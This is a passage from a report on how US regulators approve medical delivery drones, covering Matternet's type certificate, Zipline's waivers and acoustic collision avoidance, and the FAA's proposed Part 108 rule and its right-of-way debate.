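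The whole-aircraft approach is weakest at finding software faults, which often depend on rare combinations of events that a few thousand hours of flying may never produce. The May 2019 crash required both strong vibration and two motion sensors that disagreed. Reviewers of the code could have checked what the drone does when its sensors disagree, without waiting for it to happen in flight. The criteria do not forbid such a review, and applicants must induce any further failures they consider probable, but they have to think of those failures first.

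The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, asked for specific requirements on lost or degraded navigation. The FAA replied that degraded navigation does not raise the same concern as a degraded or lost command link, since a drone may have a poor satellite signal on the ground and a good one above the trees. The January 2019 accident over Lake Zurich, which began with a lost satellite signal, is a reason to doubt this. The FAA's criteria do cover such a case, because the applicant must show by test that even a complete loss of satellite navigation does not cause a loss of control or containment.

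The union also asked for a description of how drones, which pilots of crewed aircraft can hardly see, would avoid other aircraft. The FAA agreed, but applicants have to describe collision-avoidance equipment only if they want it included in the approval. Agricultural pilots, who fly low over fields, asked for criteria to prevent collisions. The FAA replied that limits on where the drone may fly, rather than features built into the aircraft, would minimise the risk. This leaves much of the responsibility for preventing collisions to the later operating approval.

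Drone companies thought the tests were too strict. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, argued in its comments on Wing's drone that one failure should not automatically restart the count of test hours. It wanted the FAA to adjust the remaining hours to the risk if the company could find the cause and prove a fix. The FAA replied that it would decide whether to require more hours, up to a full restart, based on how much redesign the fix needed.

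The statistics support part of the coalition's case. If a company flies 1,000 hours with one failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 211 hours, compared with one in 333 hours if there were no failures. Getting back to the lower bound would take about 580 more hours, assuming the fix achieved nothing. A proven fix should reduce that number, but after a substantial redesign the old hours are little evidence about the new aircraft's faults. Leaving the FAA's engineers to decide how much flying to repeat is reasonable, but companies cannot know in advance how much more testing a failure will require.

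The coalition also wanted credit for drones that detect a problem and land early in a safe place. The FAA acknowledged the possible safety benefit but would still count any landing outside the agreed sites as a failure. It reasoned that this test measures how often things go wrong, while the induced-failure tests cover the consequences. The distinction is sound, but the rule might tempt a maker to let a drone keep flying during the test when it should land.

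### One certified delivery drone

The M2 also needed its own noise limits, so the FAA wrote a rule that applies only to this model. The rule, *Noise Certification Standards* (2022), appeared in the Federal Register on 12 September 2022, five days after Matternet announced the certificate.

Matternet's vice president of regulatory strategy, Jim O'Sullivan, saw the certificate as part of a move from exemptions and waivers to standard regulation. Matternet had been flying with UPS, which held the operator certificate, under an exemption that allowed flights without a type certificate. Andreas Raptopoulos, Matternet's chief executive, told Aerospace America that the company could now work with other certified carriers, such as Ameriflight, a cargo airline that carries chemotherapy drugs in small propeller planes.

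By 2024 the FAA had published criteria for 12 drone designs, including delivery drones from Amazon, Zipline, Wing, Flirtey, Wingcopter and Flytrex, but Matternet's appears to be the only delivery drone system with an FAA type certificate. Matternet itself made that claim in the headline of a press release on 28 May 2026, and its competitors would have good reason to contradict it if it were false.

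Time and cost explain much of this. The early estimate for the whole process was 90 days. One of the companies that ASSURE followed gave up after 20 months, and another had not started its test flights after 25. The FAA could take more than three months to review a single manual. It also changed its document templates, replaced project managers and required a production certificate. Wing applied in September 2018 and had to ask for an extension when its application passed the three-year limit. It received its final criteria in January 2024 and still had to show that its drone met them.

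Even with the type certificate, the flights still need their own permission. In 2025 Matternet held the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver Number 107W-2025-00031*, which replaced a waiver from 2023. A certificate for one model also does not automatically extend to its successor. Matternet's product page *M3 Drone* describes a larger aircraft that carries 5 kilograms. It advertises the type certificate as an achievement of the company and does not list one for the M3.

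Most companies therefore had little to gain from finishing the process. Matternet had completed 3,700 flights for a North Carolina hospital group by the spring of 2020, more than two years before it received its certificate. Its competitors could also carry paying customers' goods under exemptions, and they continued to do so.

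## United States: Zipline's waivers, exemptions and operating limits

Zipline built its American service under a series of narrower permissions rather than a type certificate, although the FAA published final criteria for certifying its Sparrow, a fixed-wing drone that drops packages by parachute. The service began in May 2020 with emergency flights for one hospital group. By 2026, Zipline reported that the FAA had approved having one pilot supervise 100 drones.

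### Which permission covers what

Part 107, the general rule for small drones, covers aircraft that weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms) including cargo. A waiver can lift its line-of-sight rule, its limit of one drone per pilot and its requirement for three miles of visibility, but does not authorize the holder to operate as a delivery company. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2024), issued to Zipline that March, prohibits flights that "carry the property of another for compensation or hire".

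Section 44807 of the federal transport code lets the FAA exempt a drone from the need for an airworthiness certificate. Amazon received such an exemption for its MK27, and the FAA said the drone could deliver cargo without the certificate if Amazon kept to the conditions, according to PaxEx.Aero. Drones too heavy for Part 107 also need this exemption. They include Zipline's newer model, the P2, which weighs just under 63 pounds with a full 8-pound load, according to the FAA's *Reevaluation of the 2022 Final Environmental Assessment* (2026).

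A section 44807 exemption applies to the aircraft. To carry other people's goods for pay beyond line of sight, the company also needs an air carrier certificate under Part 135. Many air carrier rules are written for aircraft with a crew on board, so drone companies ask for exemptions from those too. UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone subsidiary, holds one exemption for its aircraft and another, the FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023), from parts of 26 sections of the flight rules. One of those sections requires aircraft over congested areas to stay at least 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle, which is impossible for a drone that must stay below 400 feet.

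The FAA then specifies which drones the carrier may fly and which areas it may serve in the carrier's operations specifications. According to FAA (2025), the exemption and the certificate together allow Zipline's paid deliveries. When the company wants more sites or longer hours, the agency reviews the environmental effects before amending the specifications.

### The pandemic flights of 2020

On 27 May 2020, Novant Health, a North Carolina hospital group, announced in *Nation's First Emergency Drone Operation For Hospital's Pandemic Response Launches* (2020) that it had become the first hospital system with a Part 107 waiver. Zipline flew the drones. DroneXL (2020) reported round trips of 20 to 30 miles at 80 miles an hour with up to 4 pounds of cargo. IEEE Spectrum explained that the route crossed the controlled airspace around an airport, which Part 107 normally closes to drones.

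Novant, the hospital group that held the waiver, was moving its own supplies, which may be how the flights complied with a rule that bars carrying other people's goods for hire. The FAA set the waiver to expire on 31 October 2020 or when North Carolina lifted its pandemic restrictions, whichever came first, according to JD Supra's *FAA Issues Emergency Waiver Allowing Drone Delivery of Medical Supplies*.

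UPS and Matternet had by then flown thousands of times for another North Carolina hospital group, under UPS's carrier certificate. Their drones flew fixed routes between two landing points, with a pilot at one end and an observer at the other. In 2023 UPS planned to move its pilots to a control centre in Kentucky. On a route with one pilot and two observers, this would have increased the crew from three people to four, because somebody still had to handle the drone at each end. Zipline launched all its flights from one base and dropped the packages, so it needed no crew to receive the drone at the hospital.

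### Why observers were the bottleneck

In July 2020, Zipline petitioned for exemptions from the pilot-licensing, minimum-height and fuel-reserve rules (FAA, *Petition for Exemption*, 2020). It received its Part 135 certificate in 2022. It was the fourth drone operator to get one and the first to use fixed-wing aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Zipline Wins FAA Part 135 Ticket For Drone Deliveries*.

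The certificate did not remove the need for visual observers. Under Part 135, they watched the sky around the drone, rather than the drone itself, to warn the pilot of other aircraft. UPS had to post enough observers to see everything within two miles of the drone throughout its flight.

That condition makes long deliveries impractical for a drone with Zipline's range. If an observer can reliably spot a small plane three miles away, covering a strip two miles wide on each side of the route takes one observer about every 4.5 miles. The Sparrow can fly 70 miles out and back, so delivering 4 pounds of medicine at that distance would need about 17 observers.

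### How the drone hears other aircraft

The Sparrow replaces the observers with microphones. It flies at 300 to 400 feet, in airspace it shares with small private planes. Zipline estimates in its account of the system, *Zipline* (sUAS News, 2023), that about 30% of those planes do not broadcast their position. Broadcasting equipment may also be switched off or broken, according to the *PANCAS Final Report* by SARA, a Californian company that has developed its own acoustic system.

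Zipline's engineers rejected radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, because units with enough range in every direction would weigh more than the drone. Cameras could barely detect a plane at half the range of microphones, and they did worse in cloud.

Eight microphones sit along the drone's wing, each as slim as a drinking straw to reduce drag and wind noise. A sound from one side reaches the nearer microphones first, and the software uses the delay to calculate the angle it came from. For example, if two microphones are a metre apart and the sound comes from 30 degrees off the nose, it travels half a metre farther to the second microphone and arrives about 1.5 milliseconds later. This technique, called beamforming, also helps separate the sound of an aircraft from wind noise.

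Machine-learning models then pick out sounds such as that of a propeller plane. A tracking program keeps many estimates of the aircraft's state, each with a position, direction, speed and type. It checks them against new sound every fraction of a second. Over a few seconds, the unlikely estimates drop out and the rest cluster in the aircraft's approximate direction. The planning software can then keep the drone on course, steer it away or send it home.

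Published figures for the detection range differ. Warwick's *Zipline Develops Detect-And-Avoid System For Delivery Drones* gives up to 2,000 metres, while FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries* gives two miles, or about 3,200 metres. A helicopter at 60 metres per second and a Sparrow at 27, flying toward each other, would cover the shorter distance in 23 seconds and the longer one in 37. The tracker also has to allow for the delay in sound reaching it, because sound takes more than nine seconds to travel two miles and the helicopter comes some 560 metres closer in that time.

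SARA, which sued Zipline for patent infringement, disputes Zipline's account of who invented what, and sUAS News added SARA's objection to the end of Zipline's article.

### What the FAA accepted as evidence

Zipline ran millions of simulated encounters, varying the wind, terrain, routes and traffic. It then checked the system in tens of thousands of real encounters with aircraft flown by hired pilots. Zipline's *Making aviation history, the FAA enables drone delivery at scale* also cites tens of thousands of miles of flying around the world.

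These accounts do not give the number of aircraft that the microphones missed or detected too late. If there were no misses in 20,000 encounters, the rule of three would put the miss rate below about one in 6,700, but only for the kinds of aircraft in the tests. Gliders, and balloons between burner bursts, make very little noise.

The FAA announced on 18 September 2023 that Zipline could fly without observers. FAA (2023) gives the location as Salt Lake City, and trade reports at the time also named Bentonville, Arkansas. The agency told Zipline that the arguments behind earlier exemptions for UPS and Matternet also applied to its case, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Authorizes Zipline for BVLOS Flights*.

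UPS wanted to replace observers with a ground radar near The Villages in Florida. In its decision of 6 September 2023, the FAA reasoned that crewed aircraft seldom fly below 400 feet except near airports, and that human observers get tired and distracted. It also relied on UPS's own test data, which indicated, in words taken from the company's petition, an "equal or greater level of safety" compared with using observers.

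The exemption allowed UPS to use a detection system once the FAA had validated it, but did not approve the radar itself. That approval would come separately, through the operations specifications. This division is sensible, although the public can comment on the principle but never sees the most important test, the FAA's validation of the radar.

### Conditions on the flights

Zipline's 2023 exemption came with 95 conditions, and FreightWaves reports that they mirrored those for UPS and two other companies. The conditions included keeping a list of every component in the aircraft and submitting a collision-avoidance plan for each location. The table compares the UPS exemption with Zipline's March 2024 Part 107 waiver, which covers the P2.

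| Subject | UPS exemption, September 2023 | Zipline waiver, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Below 400 feet | No higher than 400 feet |
| Routes | Ground-risk assessment that maps obstacles; coordination with the FAA in controlled airspace | Planned before take-off, inside a programmed boundary, only at the places named in the application |
| Other aircraft | An FAA-accepted avoidance plan for each area; the drone gives way to all crewed aircraft | Observers watch two miles around the drone; the drone gives way to all other aircraft |
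| Weather | Visual flight rules, by UPS's own account | Low visibility and flight near cloud, within limits set in Zipline's application |
| Crew | FAA-approved training; a third-class medical certificate for pilots | Documented training, a safety briefing before operations and at least one observer |
| Maintenance | A trained crew member inspects the drone before each flight | A signed log of all repairs and a test flight after maintenance |
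| Reporting | Interventions, incidents and accidents within 24 hours, then a final report on the cause; data on the detection system | Accident reports under the standing federal rules; logs on request |

Both operators must also publish a notice to pilots about their flights. The UPS pilot has to alert air traffic control at once if a drone flies away.

The waiver allows flight in reduced visibility, based on a Zipline document titled "Zero Visibility Waiver", but it still requires observers to watch the sky for two miles around the drone, which nobody can do in fog. The P2 also had to have a working detect-and-avoid system, so the FAA may have regarded the observers as a second safeguard for when they could see.

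The waiver also required the drone to receive other aircraft's position broadcasts but forbade it to transmit its own, so it would not appear on pilots' traffic displays. The drone's markings had to be visible from one mile by day, and its lights from three miles at night.

### From 20 deliveries a day to 100 drones per pilot

The FAA relaxed its limits in steps. For Pea Ridge, Arkansas, the 2022 environmental assessment assumed 20 deliveries a day, in daylight and not on holidays. In 2023 the FAA cleared an increase to 100 a day, with flights on holidays and until 10 p.m. It cleared the P2 in May 2025. In February 2026 it considered 400 deliveries a day around the clock, about 5% of them at night, and concluded that the 2022 assessment was still adequate.

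In December 2025 the FAA completed the environmental assessment for a larger operation in Dallas, with up to 75 sites, each with as many as 20 docks where drones land and recharge. Zipline and Wing, another delivery company, already shared the airspace there by exchanging planned routes through a common traffic-management system. According to 50 Sky Shades, the companies tested the system in simulations and then in thousands of live flights before the FAA issued its authorisations.

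The FAA relaxed its rules for supervising several drones between two waivers issued two months apart. In January 2024, another *Certificate of Waiver* (FAA, 2024) let one Zipline pilot operate up to 30 drones and was valid for less than a year. A drone that lost its control link and did not quickly regain it could not continue its flight. The March waiver raised the limit to 35 drones and ran until January 2028. A drone that lost its link could now follow the procedure in Zipline's application, and operations had to stop "as soon as possible" in a safe manner, whereas the earlier waiver had simply required them to stop. The change makes sense because stopping at once can bring down a working drone, as it did over Lake Zurich.

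Both waivers excluded paid deliveries. Zipline was then testing the P2 before its first commercial use, and probably used the waivers mainly for those tests. Meanwhile, the Sparrow carried customers' goods under Part 135.

In a presentation to an international aviation meeting in May 2026, Zipline (2026) listed the approvals that had let its service grow: 100 drones per pilot, flight in zero visibility, a remote control centre and a process for managing changes. The type certificate criteria for Matternet's M2 were written for at most 20 drones per pilot.

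Whether one person can supervise 100 drones depends on how often each drone needs help. If each needed five minutes of the pilot's attention every ten flight hours, 30 drones would take up 15 minutes of every hour, and 100 would take up 50, leaving only 10 minutes for anything unexpected. If each needed the same help only once every 100 flight hours, 100 drones would take up five minutes of every hour. The presentation has no figure for how often Zipline's pilots step in.

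Averages also don't show the worst case, in which a storm or a network failure causes many drones to need help at once. The 2024 waivers partly addressed this problem by requiring that a fault in one drone not affect the others, and that routes keep faults from spreading.

UPS told the FAA that its remote control centre would have a fibre connection, a cable connection as backup and a mobile connection as a third. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, wanted UPS to define performance requirements for the mobile network, such as availability and delay, and wanted the FAA to check them against data collected from UPS. The FAA chose a looser requirement, under which the operator submits an assessment of coverage, a plan for monitoring the link and procedures for losing it, and the FAA decides whether to accept them.

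An agreed process for changes matters because software companies change their products constantly. The 2024 waivers required a new application or an amendment for any other model of drone. Matternet's exemption with UPS already had a lighter procedure for updates. Matternet asked to change the M2's control system on 1 October 2021, and the FAA approved the change on 28 October. Zipline argues that regulators should let companies learn from operations without "resetting approvals for every deployment". But a modest software change can have large effects, as the motion-sensor setting did in the M2 that crashed in May 2019. Someone has to decide which changes are small enough for the quick procedure.

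### One exemption as a template

Zipline's permission appears to have been the FAA's first "summary grant" for flights beyond line of sight, in which the agency approves a petition because it resembles one it has already approved. According to FreightWaves, the FAA had chosen companies in 2023 to cover four uses: medical delivery, parcel delivery, inspection and the development of flight systems. Another medical delivery company could then use Zipline's conditions as a checklist.

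The FAA had reused its reasoning in this way before. It had let another drone operator's pilots fly with a third-class medical certificate, which they renew every two or five years depending on age. When UPS asked for the same permission, the agency repeated the argument that the drones were highly automated, and added that the screen must not rely on colour alone to warn pilots with restricted colour vision.

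Aircraft approvals can also carry over to other operators. Flying's *Ameriflight Gets FAA OK for Drone Operation* reports that the cargo airline Ameriflight obtained an exemption to add the M2 to its fleet. The FAA also keeps a public list of drones it has reviewed under section 44807. The manufacturer's announcement *blueflite added to FAA section 44807* (sUAS News, 2026) claims that only six companies have a drone of 55 pounds or less in the list's appendix of aircraft approved for specific applications. An operator that buys one of these drones still needs its own approval.

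It is unclear how widely the template applies. The UPS and Zipline cases were similar in height, purpose and conditions, but UPS relied on ground radar and Zipline on microphones aboard its drones. Testing one system provides no evidence about the other. A summary grant can let the FAA avoid repeating the same arguments, but each new detection system still needs its own tests.

### Permission by stages and its critics

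The FAA calls its method "crawl-walk-run". It allows small operations first, then uses their data to decide what to allow next and to write general rules. This approach let Zipline begin flying for hospitals in 2020, when nobody could have shown that a drone could safely avoid aircraft by sound. It also meant that a mistake would have affected only a few routes at a time.

Companies complain that the stages take too long. More than three years passed between Zipline's first petition and its permission to fly without observers, although it had flown without them in other countries for years. Zipline wants regulators to recognise foreign data. Foreign flight hours are good evidence of how reliable motors, batteries and parachutes are, but much weaker evidence of how well drones avoid other aircraft. In Rwanda, Zipline had argued that the sky was so empty that its drones did not need to detect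 other aircraft. The FAA could move fairly quickly once a precedent existed. It decided the UPS petition in under six months, whereas Matternet's type certificate took more than four years.

Others think the FAA grants too much without proper rules. In comments on the UPS petition, the pilots' union, the Transport Workers Union and an individual all wanted rulemaking to replace one-off exemptions, and one of the unions warned that exemptions could erode safety. The FAA replied that it had moved at a deliberate pace, with only six operators holding exemptions for package delivery under Part 135, and that the data would support a general rule. That rule is still not final. Zipline's 2023 permission was due to expire after two years, so planning around it meant counting on renewal. The January 2024 waiver also repeats two of its conditions, which suggests some haste.

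The complaint about public scrutiny is the most convincing. In May 2023 the FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; Zipline, Inc* (2023) announced Zipline's plan to replace observers with detect-and-avoid and gave the public 20 days to respond. Ten aviation associations, including those of balloonists, helicopter operators and agricultural pilots, called this "wholly inadequate" in a joint letter and asked for 60 days (NBAA, 2023).

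More time would only partly have helped, because the test results were confidential. In both the UPS and Zipline cases, the pilots' union and the National Agricultural Aviation Association said they had not seen enough evidence to judge. The FAA answered that its staff had reviewed the confidential material. It added that agricultural pilots, who work below 400 feet, could follow the daily notices to see where drones would fly. Companies can fairly protect their designs, but publishing a count of encounters and misses would reveal little about how the microphones work.

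The Arkansas expansion raises a similar problem. In 2022 the public had 14 days to comment on an assessment of 20 deliveries a day, and the FAA received six submissions. The agency later relied on that assessment for increases to 100 and then 400 a day. In 2026 it partly justified the increase to 400 by calling it similar to existing conditions, which by then meant 100 flights a day. Each increase looks modest compared with the previous level, but the total has risen twentyfold. Most people in the operating area of about 1,200 square miles will still see few drones, but residents near the launch site, a Walmart car park, could have up to 800 departures and arrivals a day.

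The case for granting permission in stages is most vulnerable on reporting. In December 2025 Zipline petitioned to stop submitting reports of equipment failures and summaries of flights interrupted by mechanical trouble, according to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption* (2025). The company considered some of the reports redundant and argued that, in highly automated flight, determining whether a fault or something else had caused a diversion required time-consuming analysis. Agricultural pilots objected in NAAA (2026) that separate FAA offices rely on the separate reports and that Zipline should continue this analysis. Their objection has merit, because the FAA uses data from operators to justify this staged approach.

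## The proposed US rule to replace case-by-case permission

On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed the kind of general rule that critics of its exemptions had asked for. The new Part 108 would cover drone flights beyond visual line of sight at or below 400 feet, including package delivery, farming, surveying and public safety work. A companion, Part 146, would regulate the companies that supply traffic data for these flights. FR Tracker's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) reproduces the summary of the 180-page proposal, in which the FAA promises "a predictable and clear pathway" to routine flights. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, had long wanted this. It argues in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that waivers and exemptions allowed new uses but kept them small.

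The rule was not final as of 8 December 2026, and the FAA has not published the final draft, so the details below come from the 2025 proposal and may change.

### Permits and certificates

The FAA would issue two kinds of authorisation. Lower-risk operations would need a permit, which the agency expects to grant quickly. Higher-risk operations would need a certificate, and the FAA would examine those applicants thoroughly and supervise them more closely afterwards. For package delivery, the type required would depend on weight, fleet size, cargo and the number of people nearby.

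| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight including cargo | Up to 55 pounds | Up to 110 pounds |
| Fleet | Up to 100 drones | Usually no fixed limit |
| Population | Category 3 or lower | All five categories |
| Hazardous materials | Barred, with a narrow exception | Possible, with staff training and set procedures |
| Safety management system | Not required | Required |

Permits would last 24 months, and applicants would have to apply 120 days ahead. A safety management system is a company's documented routine for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the measures work. The permit limits come from Supply Chain Dive, and most of the other details come from *Part 108 Explained*, a summary by the training company Pilot Institute.

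Matternet's M2, at 29 pounds, is well under the permit's weight limit. Zipline's P2 exceeds it when fully loaded, so Zipline would need a certificate to fly even one. Its planned Dallas operation would probably also exceed 100 drones.

Cargo could also place a medical operator in the higher tier. American transport rules generally exempt blood for transfusion from the hazardous-materials requirements, but they cover patient samples likely to contain an infectious agent. A company carrying only transfusion blood might therefore need only a permit, while one delivering patient samples to a microbiology laboratory might need the higher-tier approval.

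### Population categories and hospitals

The FAA would sort flight areas into five categories by the number of people nearby. Pilot Institute summarises them as follows.

| Category | People nearby | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No group of 10 or more within a mile | Stay 50 feet from uninvolved people |
| 2 | A group of 10 or more within a mile | No control link on the unlicensed frequencies that Wi-Fi also uses |
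| 3 | A group of 25 or more within a mile | Check the planned route against those of other drones |
| 4 | A group of 100 or more within half a mile | Hold a certificate |
| 5 | A group of 2,500 or more within half a mile | Detect and avoid aircraft that do not broadcast their position |

Starting with Category 3, each category adds to the conditions of the one below. Flights over large open-air gatherings, such as concerts, would remain prohibited.

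Taken literally, these definitions would bar permit holders from flying to most hospitals. A hospital with 100 people in it is a group of 100, so a drone landing there would be in Category 4, and a large city hospital can hold 2,500. The outcome depends on how the FAA counts people. A map of residents would show few people at a hospital, while a map that includes jobs, like the Swiss one, would show many. The FAA expects permit holders to deliver mostly in housing developments and areas of single-family homes, according to Supply Chain Dive. The permit therefore seems better suited to a pharmacy sending pills to patients than to a laboratory collecting samples from hospitals.

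### A declaration by the manufacturer

Drones under Part 108 would not need a type certificate or any other traditional airworthiness approval. The FAA would instead use a procedure called airworthiness acceptance:

1. An industry body writes a standard for a class of drone, and the FAA accepts it as a means of compliance.
2. The manufacturer tests its drone against the standard and sets operating limits for it.
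3. The manufacturer signs a declaration of compliance, and the FAA decides whether to accept it.
4. The manufacturer then tests and inspects each drone it builds, collects flight data and keeps it for at least two years, and opens its facilities and records to the FAA on request.

The proposed rule would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, although delivery drones would be much lighter. Foreign manufacturers could take part only if their country has an airworthiness agreement with the United States that covers drones. Pilot Institute expects this to exclude the Chinese company DJI.

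The proposed rule would clearly appeal to a company such as Wing, which waited more than five years for its final certification criteria. Matternet would lose much of the advantage it spent four years earning, because competitors could reach the same customers with a declaration.

The May 2019 crash in Zurich shows a strength and a limit of this approach. A manufacturer that had to sign a declaration against the industry's parachute standard would have had good reason to check the edge that cut the M2's parachute line. But the emergency began with an unexplained vibration and a choice about which motion sensors to compare, and a standard covers only the faults its writers thought of. In Europe, EASA checks the drone's design from SAIL IV upwards. The FAA would rely on the manufacturer's declaration even for a 110-pound drone over a city centre, and its main check would be its right to inspect.

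### Who is responsible for a flight

Part 107 makes one licensed pilot responsible for each flight, whereas Part 108 would make the company responsible. The company would appoint an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators, who watch the drones and step in if necessary. Neither role would require an FAA licence. A flight coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the drone model, then five hours on it every 12 months. Pilot Institute also lists limits of 14 working hours a day and 50 a week.

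The proposed rule would require less of flight coordinators than Matternet required of its Zurich flight directors or the FAA required of UPS's drone pilots. The FAA justifies this by pointing to the drones' automation, writing in the proposal that the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease". Aviation experience would have helped little in the two Zurich crashes, because the flight director had no chance to step in. It could matter more in a storm, when one coordinator might have to decide which of dozens of drones to land first.

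The FAA would still decide case by case whether an operator may fly several drones at once, even though the manufacturer's manual would state how many drones a coordinator may supervise. Other operators would not automatically be allowed to fly 100 drones per pilot, as Zipline is.

### Outside services for traffic separation

Operators would use "automated data service providers" to keep their drones apart. Each operator would send its provider a plan for a block of airspace with a start and end time. If one drone had reserved a corridor from 14:00 to 14:04 and another operator wanted to cross it at 14:02, the software would find the overlap before take-off, and the second drone would leave a few minutes later or take another route. During the flight, the service would check that each drone stayed inside its block. Zipline and Wing already exchange routes in this way over Dallas.

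The FAA would approve and regulate the providers. An operator could act as its own provider, but a small medical company could instead buy the service, which would be expensive to build.

Helicopter pilots do not normally reserve blocks of airspace, so this kind of planning does little to separate drones from helicopters. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson disagree about how much to rely on planning before take-off rather than adjustments in flight.

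### What would change for a medical operator

A company delivering for hospitals would no longer have to ask for four things:

- a Part 107 waiver of the line-of-sight rule, which the FAA would stop granting;
- a section 44807 exemption or a type certificate for its drone;
- an air carrier certificate under Part 135, with the exemptions from rules written for crews on board;
- permission to replace visual observers with a detection system.

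In return, the company would need FAA approval for each area it serves. Its application would have to show the area's boundaries, the approximate number of flights a day and the sites for take-off, landing and loading. The company would also have to ensure radio coverage and have a procedure for a lost link. It would have to control public access to the launch sites, which may be difficult in a hospital car park.

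Security duties are the proposed rule's largest addition to what the waivers required. Supervisors, coordinators and other "covered personnel" would undergo checks by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which could include fingerprints and criminal records. Delivery companies would need a TSA security programme and a plan against cyber-attacks. If the term "covered personnel" includes everyone who loads a drone, laboratory technicians could need clearance before packing a blood sample. Operators would also have new reporting duties, including submitting monthly flight data.

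A large carrier with a compliance department would probably gain from replacing case-by-case permission with a rule. A hospital group flying its own supplies under a single Part 107 waiver, as Novant did in 2020, might not, because it could no longer use such a waiver and might need a certificate instead.

It is also unclear how operators will move to Part 108. Aerospace America reports that the FAA "anticipates" they will do so when their exemptions expire and "a reasonable transition can occur", and quotes the head of a drone security company asking for more detail. An operator could face a gap in its permission to fly if its exemption expires before the FAA has accepted a standard for its type of drone.

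### Which aircraft must give way

Today a drone gives way to every crewed aircraft. Among crewed aircraft, priority depends largely on manoeuvrability, so an aeroplane gives way to a balloon. Part 108 would make priority also depend on whether the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position.

Many aircraft do this with ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts position and speed. The United States requires it around the busiest airports and at high altitude, but pilots can legally fly without it over much of the countryside. The FAA would also accept simpler transmitters, called "electronic conspicuity" devices, once it had approved them.

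FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains that a drone under Part 108 would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft except in four cases:

- the aircraft is broadcasting its position with an approved device;
- it is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports;
- it is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport;
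- the flight is over a Category 5 area.

Under the proposed rule, a farmer flying low over fields in an old plane without a transmitter would have to give way to a delivery drone. So would an air ambulance with a broken transmitter landing beside a rural road, because it would not be landing at a heliport.

The pilot has to see the drone to give way to it. The P2's markings need only be visible from one mile by day, and a helicopter and a drone flying toward each other can close that distance in about 18 seconds. If the pilot first notices the drone at a quarter of a mile, less than five seconds remain.

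Outside Category 5 areas and Class B and C airspace, the drone would need to detect only aircraft that broadcast their position. The general rule would therefore require less of some drones than the FAA required of Zipline in 2023.

### What pilots and drone companies want

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, wants to keep priority based on manoeuvrability and to require drones to avoid all aircraft, with or without a transmitter. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that AOPA asked the FAA to publish a revised proposal before making the rule final. Agricultural pilots, who work at the same heights as the drones, went further in NAAA's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), arguing that many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft".

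The Air Line Pilots Association also questioned who should have the right of way. Its members would seldom have to give way to drones, because airliners broadcast their position and fly as low as the drones only near airports. The association is more concerned with the precedent the rule would set, and it had already pressed the FAA on collision avoidance in the M2 and UPS cases.

Drone companies disagree about how drones should detect other aircraft. At two FAA listening sessions for manufacturers and industry groups on 6 January 2026, participants generally supported transmitters on crewed aircraft, but some wanted drones to be required to detect all aircraft, and others did not want the rule to name a technology at all. In the written comments, some people argued that detecting aircraft that do not transmit would require prohibitively expensive equipment of unproven safety value. Some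 considered compulsory transmitters at low altitude the only workable answer.

There are few firm numbers on how many low-flying aircraft do not broadcast their position. The FAA's notice summarises about 3,100 comments, more than half of which touched on the right of way, but gives no count of these aircraft. Zipline estimates that about 30% of small planes do not broadcast. This supports the pilots' case, since a drone that detects only broadcasts would miss those planes. It also supports making transmitters compulsory, which would make most of them detectable.

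The FAA argued in the UPS case that crewed aircraft seldom fly so low away from airports. That is a fair argument for a single drone, but a fleet would encounter them more often. If a drone came near a small plane once in 1,000 flight hours, and 30% of those planes were silent, it would meet a silent one about every 3,300 hours. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying eight hours a day, would meet one about every four days. The encounter rate is hypothetical because the FAA has published no measured rate, and most encounters would not end in a collision.

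The agency considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost to pilots. In January it asked about cheaper portable devices instead, including whether they should warn the pilot when they stop working. Under the proposed rule, such a failure would reverse the right of way without the pilot knowing. The pilot would expect the drone to give way, but the drone's software would not detect the aircraft.

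AOPA's position is stronger on safety, because a duty to give way does little good when the pilot cannot see the drone, and Zipline has shown that a drone can detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The main objection is cost. The FAA complained that commenters who preferred detection by drones had offered no solutions to the practical problems, but its proposal already requires drones to detect these aircraft over the most densely populated areas, so the agency evidently thinks it is possible there.

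### Missed deadlines

In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a rule and another 16 months to finish it. The proposal was due in September 2024 and came nearly 11 months late. A White House order in June 2025 called for a proposal within 30 days and a final rule within nine months, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The FAA missed both of those deadlines too.

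The public had 60 days, until 6 October 2025, to comment on the proposed rule. The FAA refused requests for more time (FAA, 2025). On 28 January 2026 the agency reopened comments for 14 days, but only on transmitters, detection and right of way. FLYING's *FAA Seeks More Feedback on Consequential Drone Rule* called the reopening atypical.

On 10 July 2026 the FAA sent the final rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major rules before publication. A helicopter trade association noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) that interested groups could still put their case to that office. Ryan reported that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found gaps in the FAA's planning to prevent collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

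The 16 months ended on 7 December 2026. That day, the drone industry's association called for Parts 108 and 146 to be published immediately, with clear terms for companies that already hold waivers. On the morning of 8 December, the rule was still under White House review.

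## London: hospital samples and what health authorities require of the cargo

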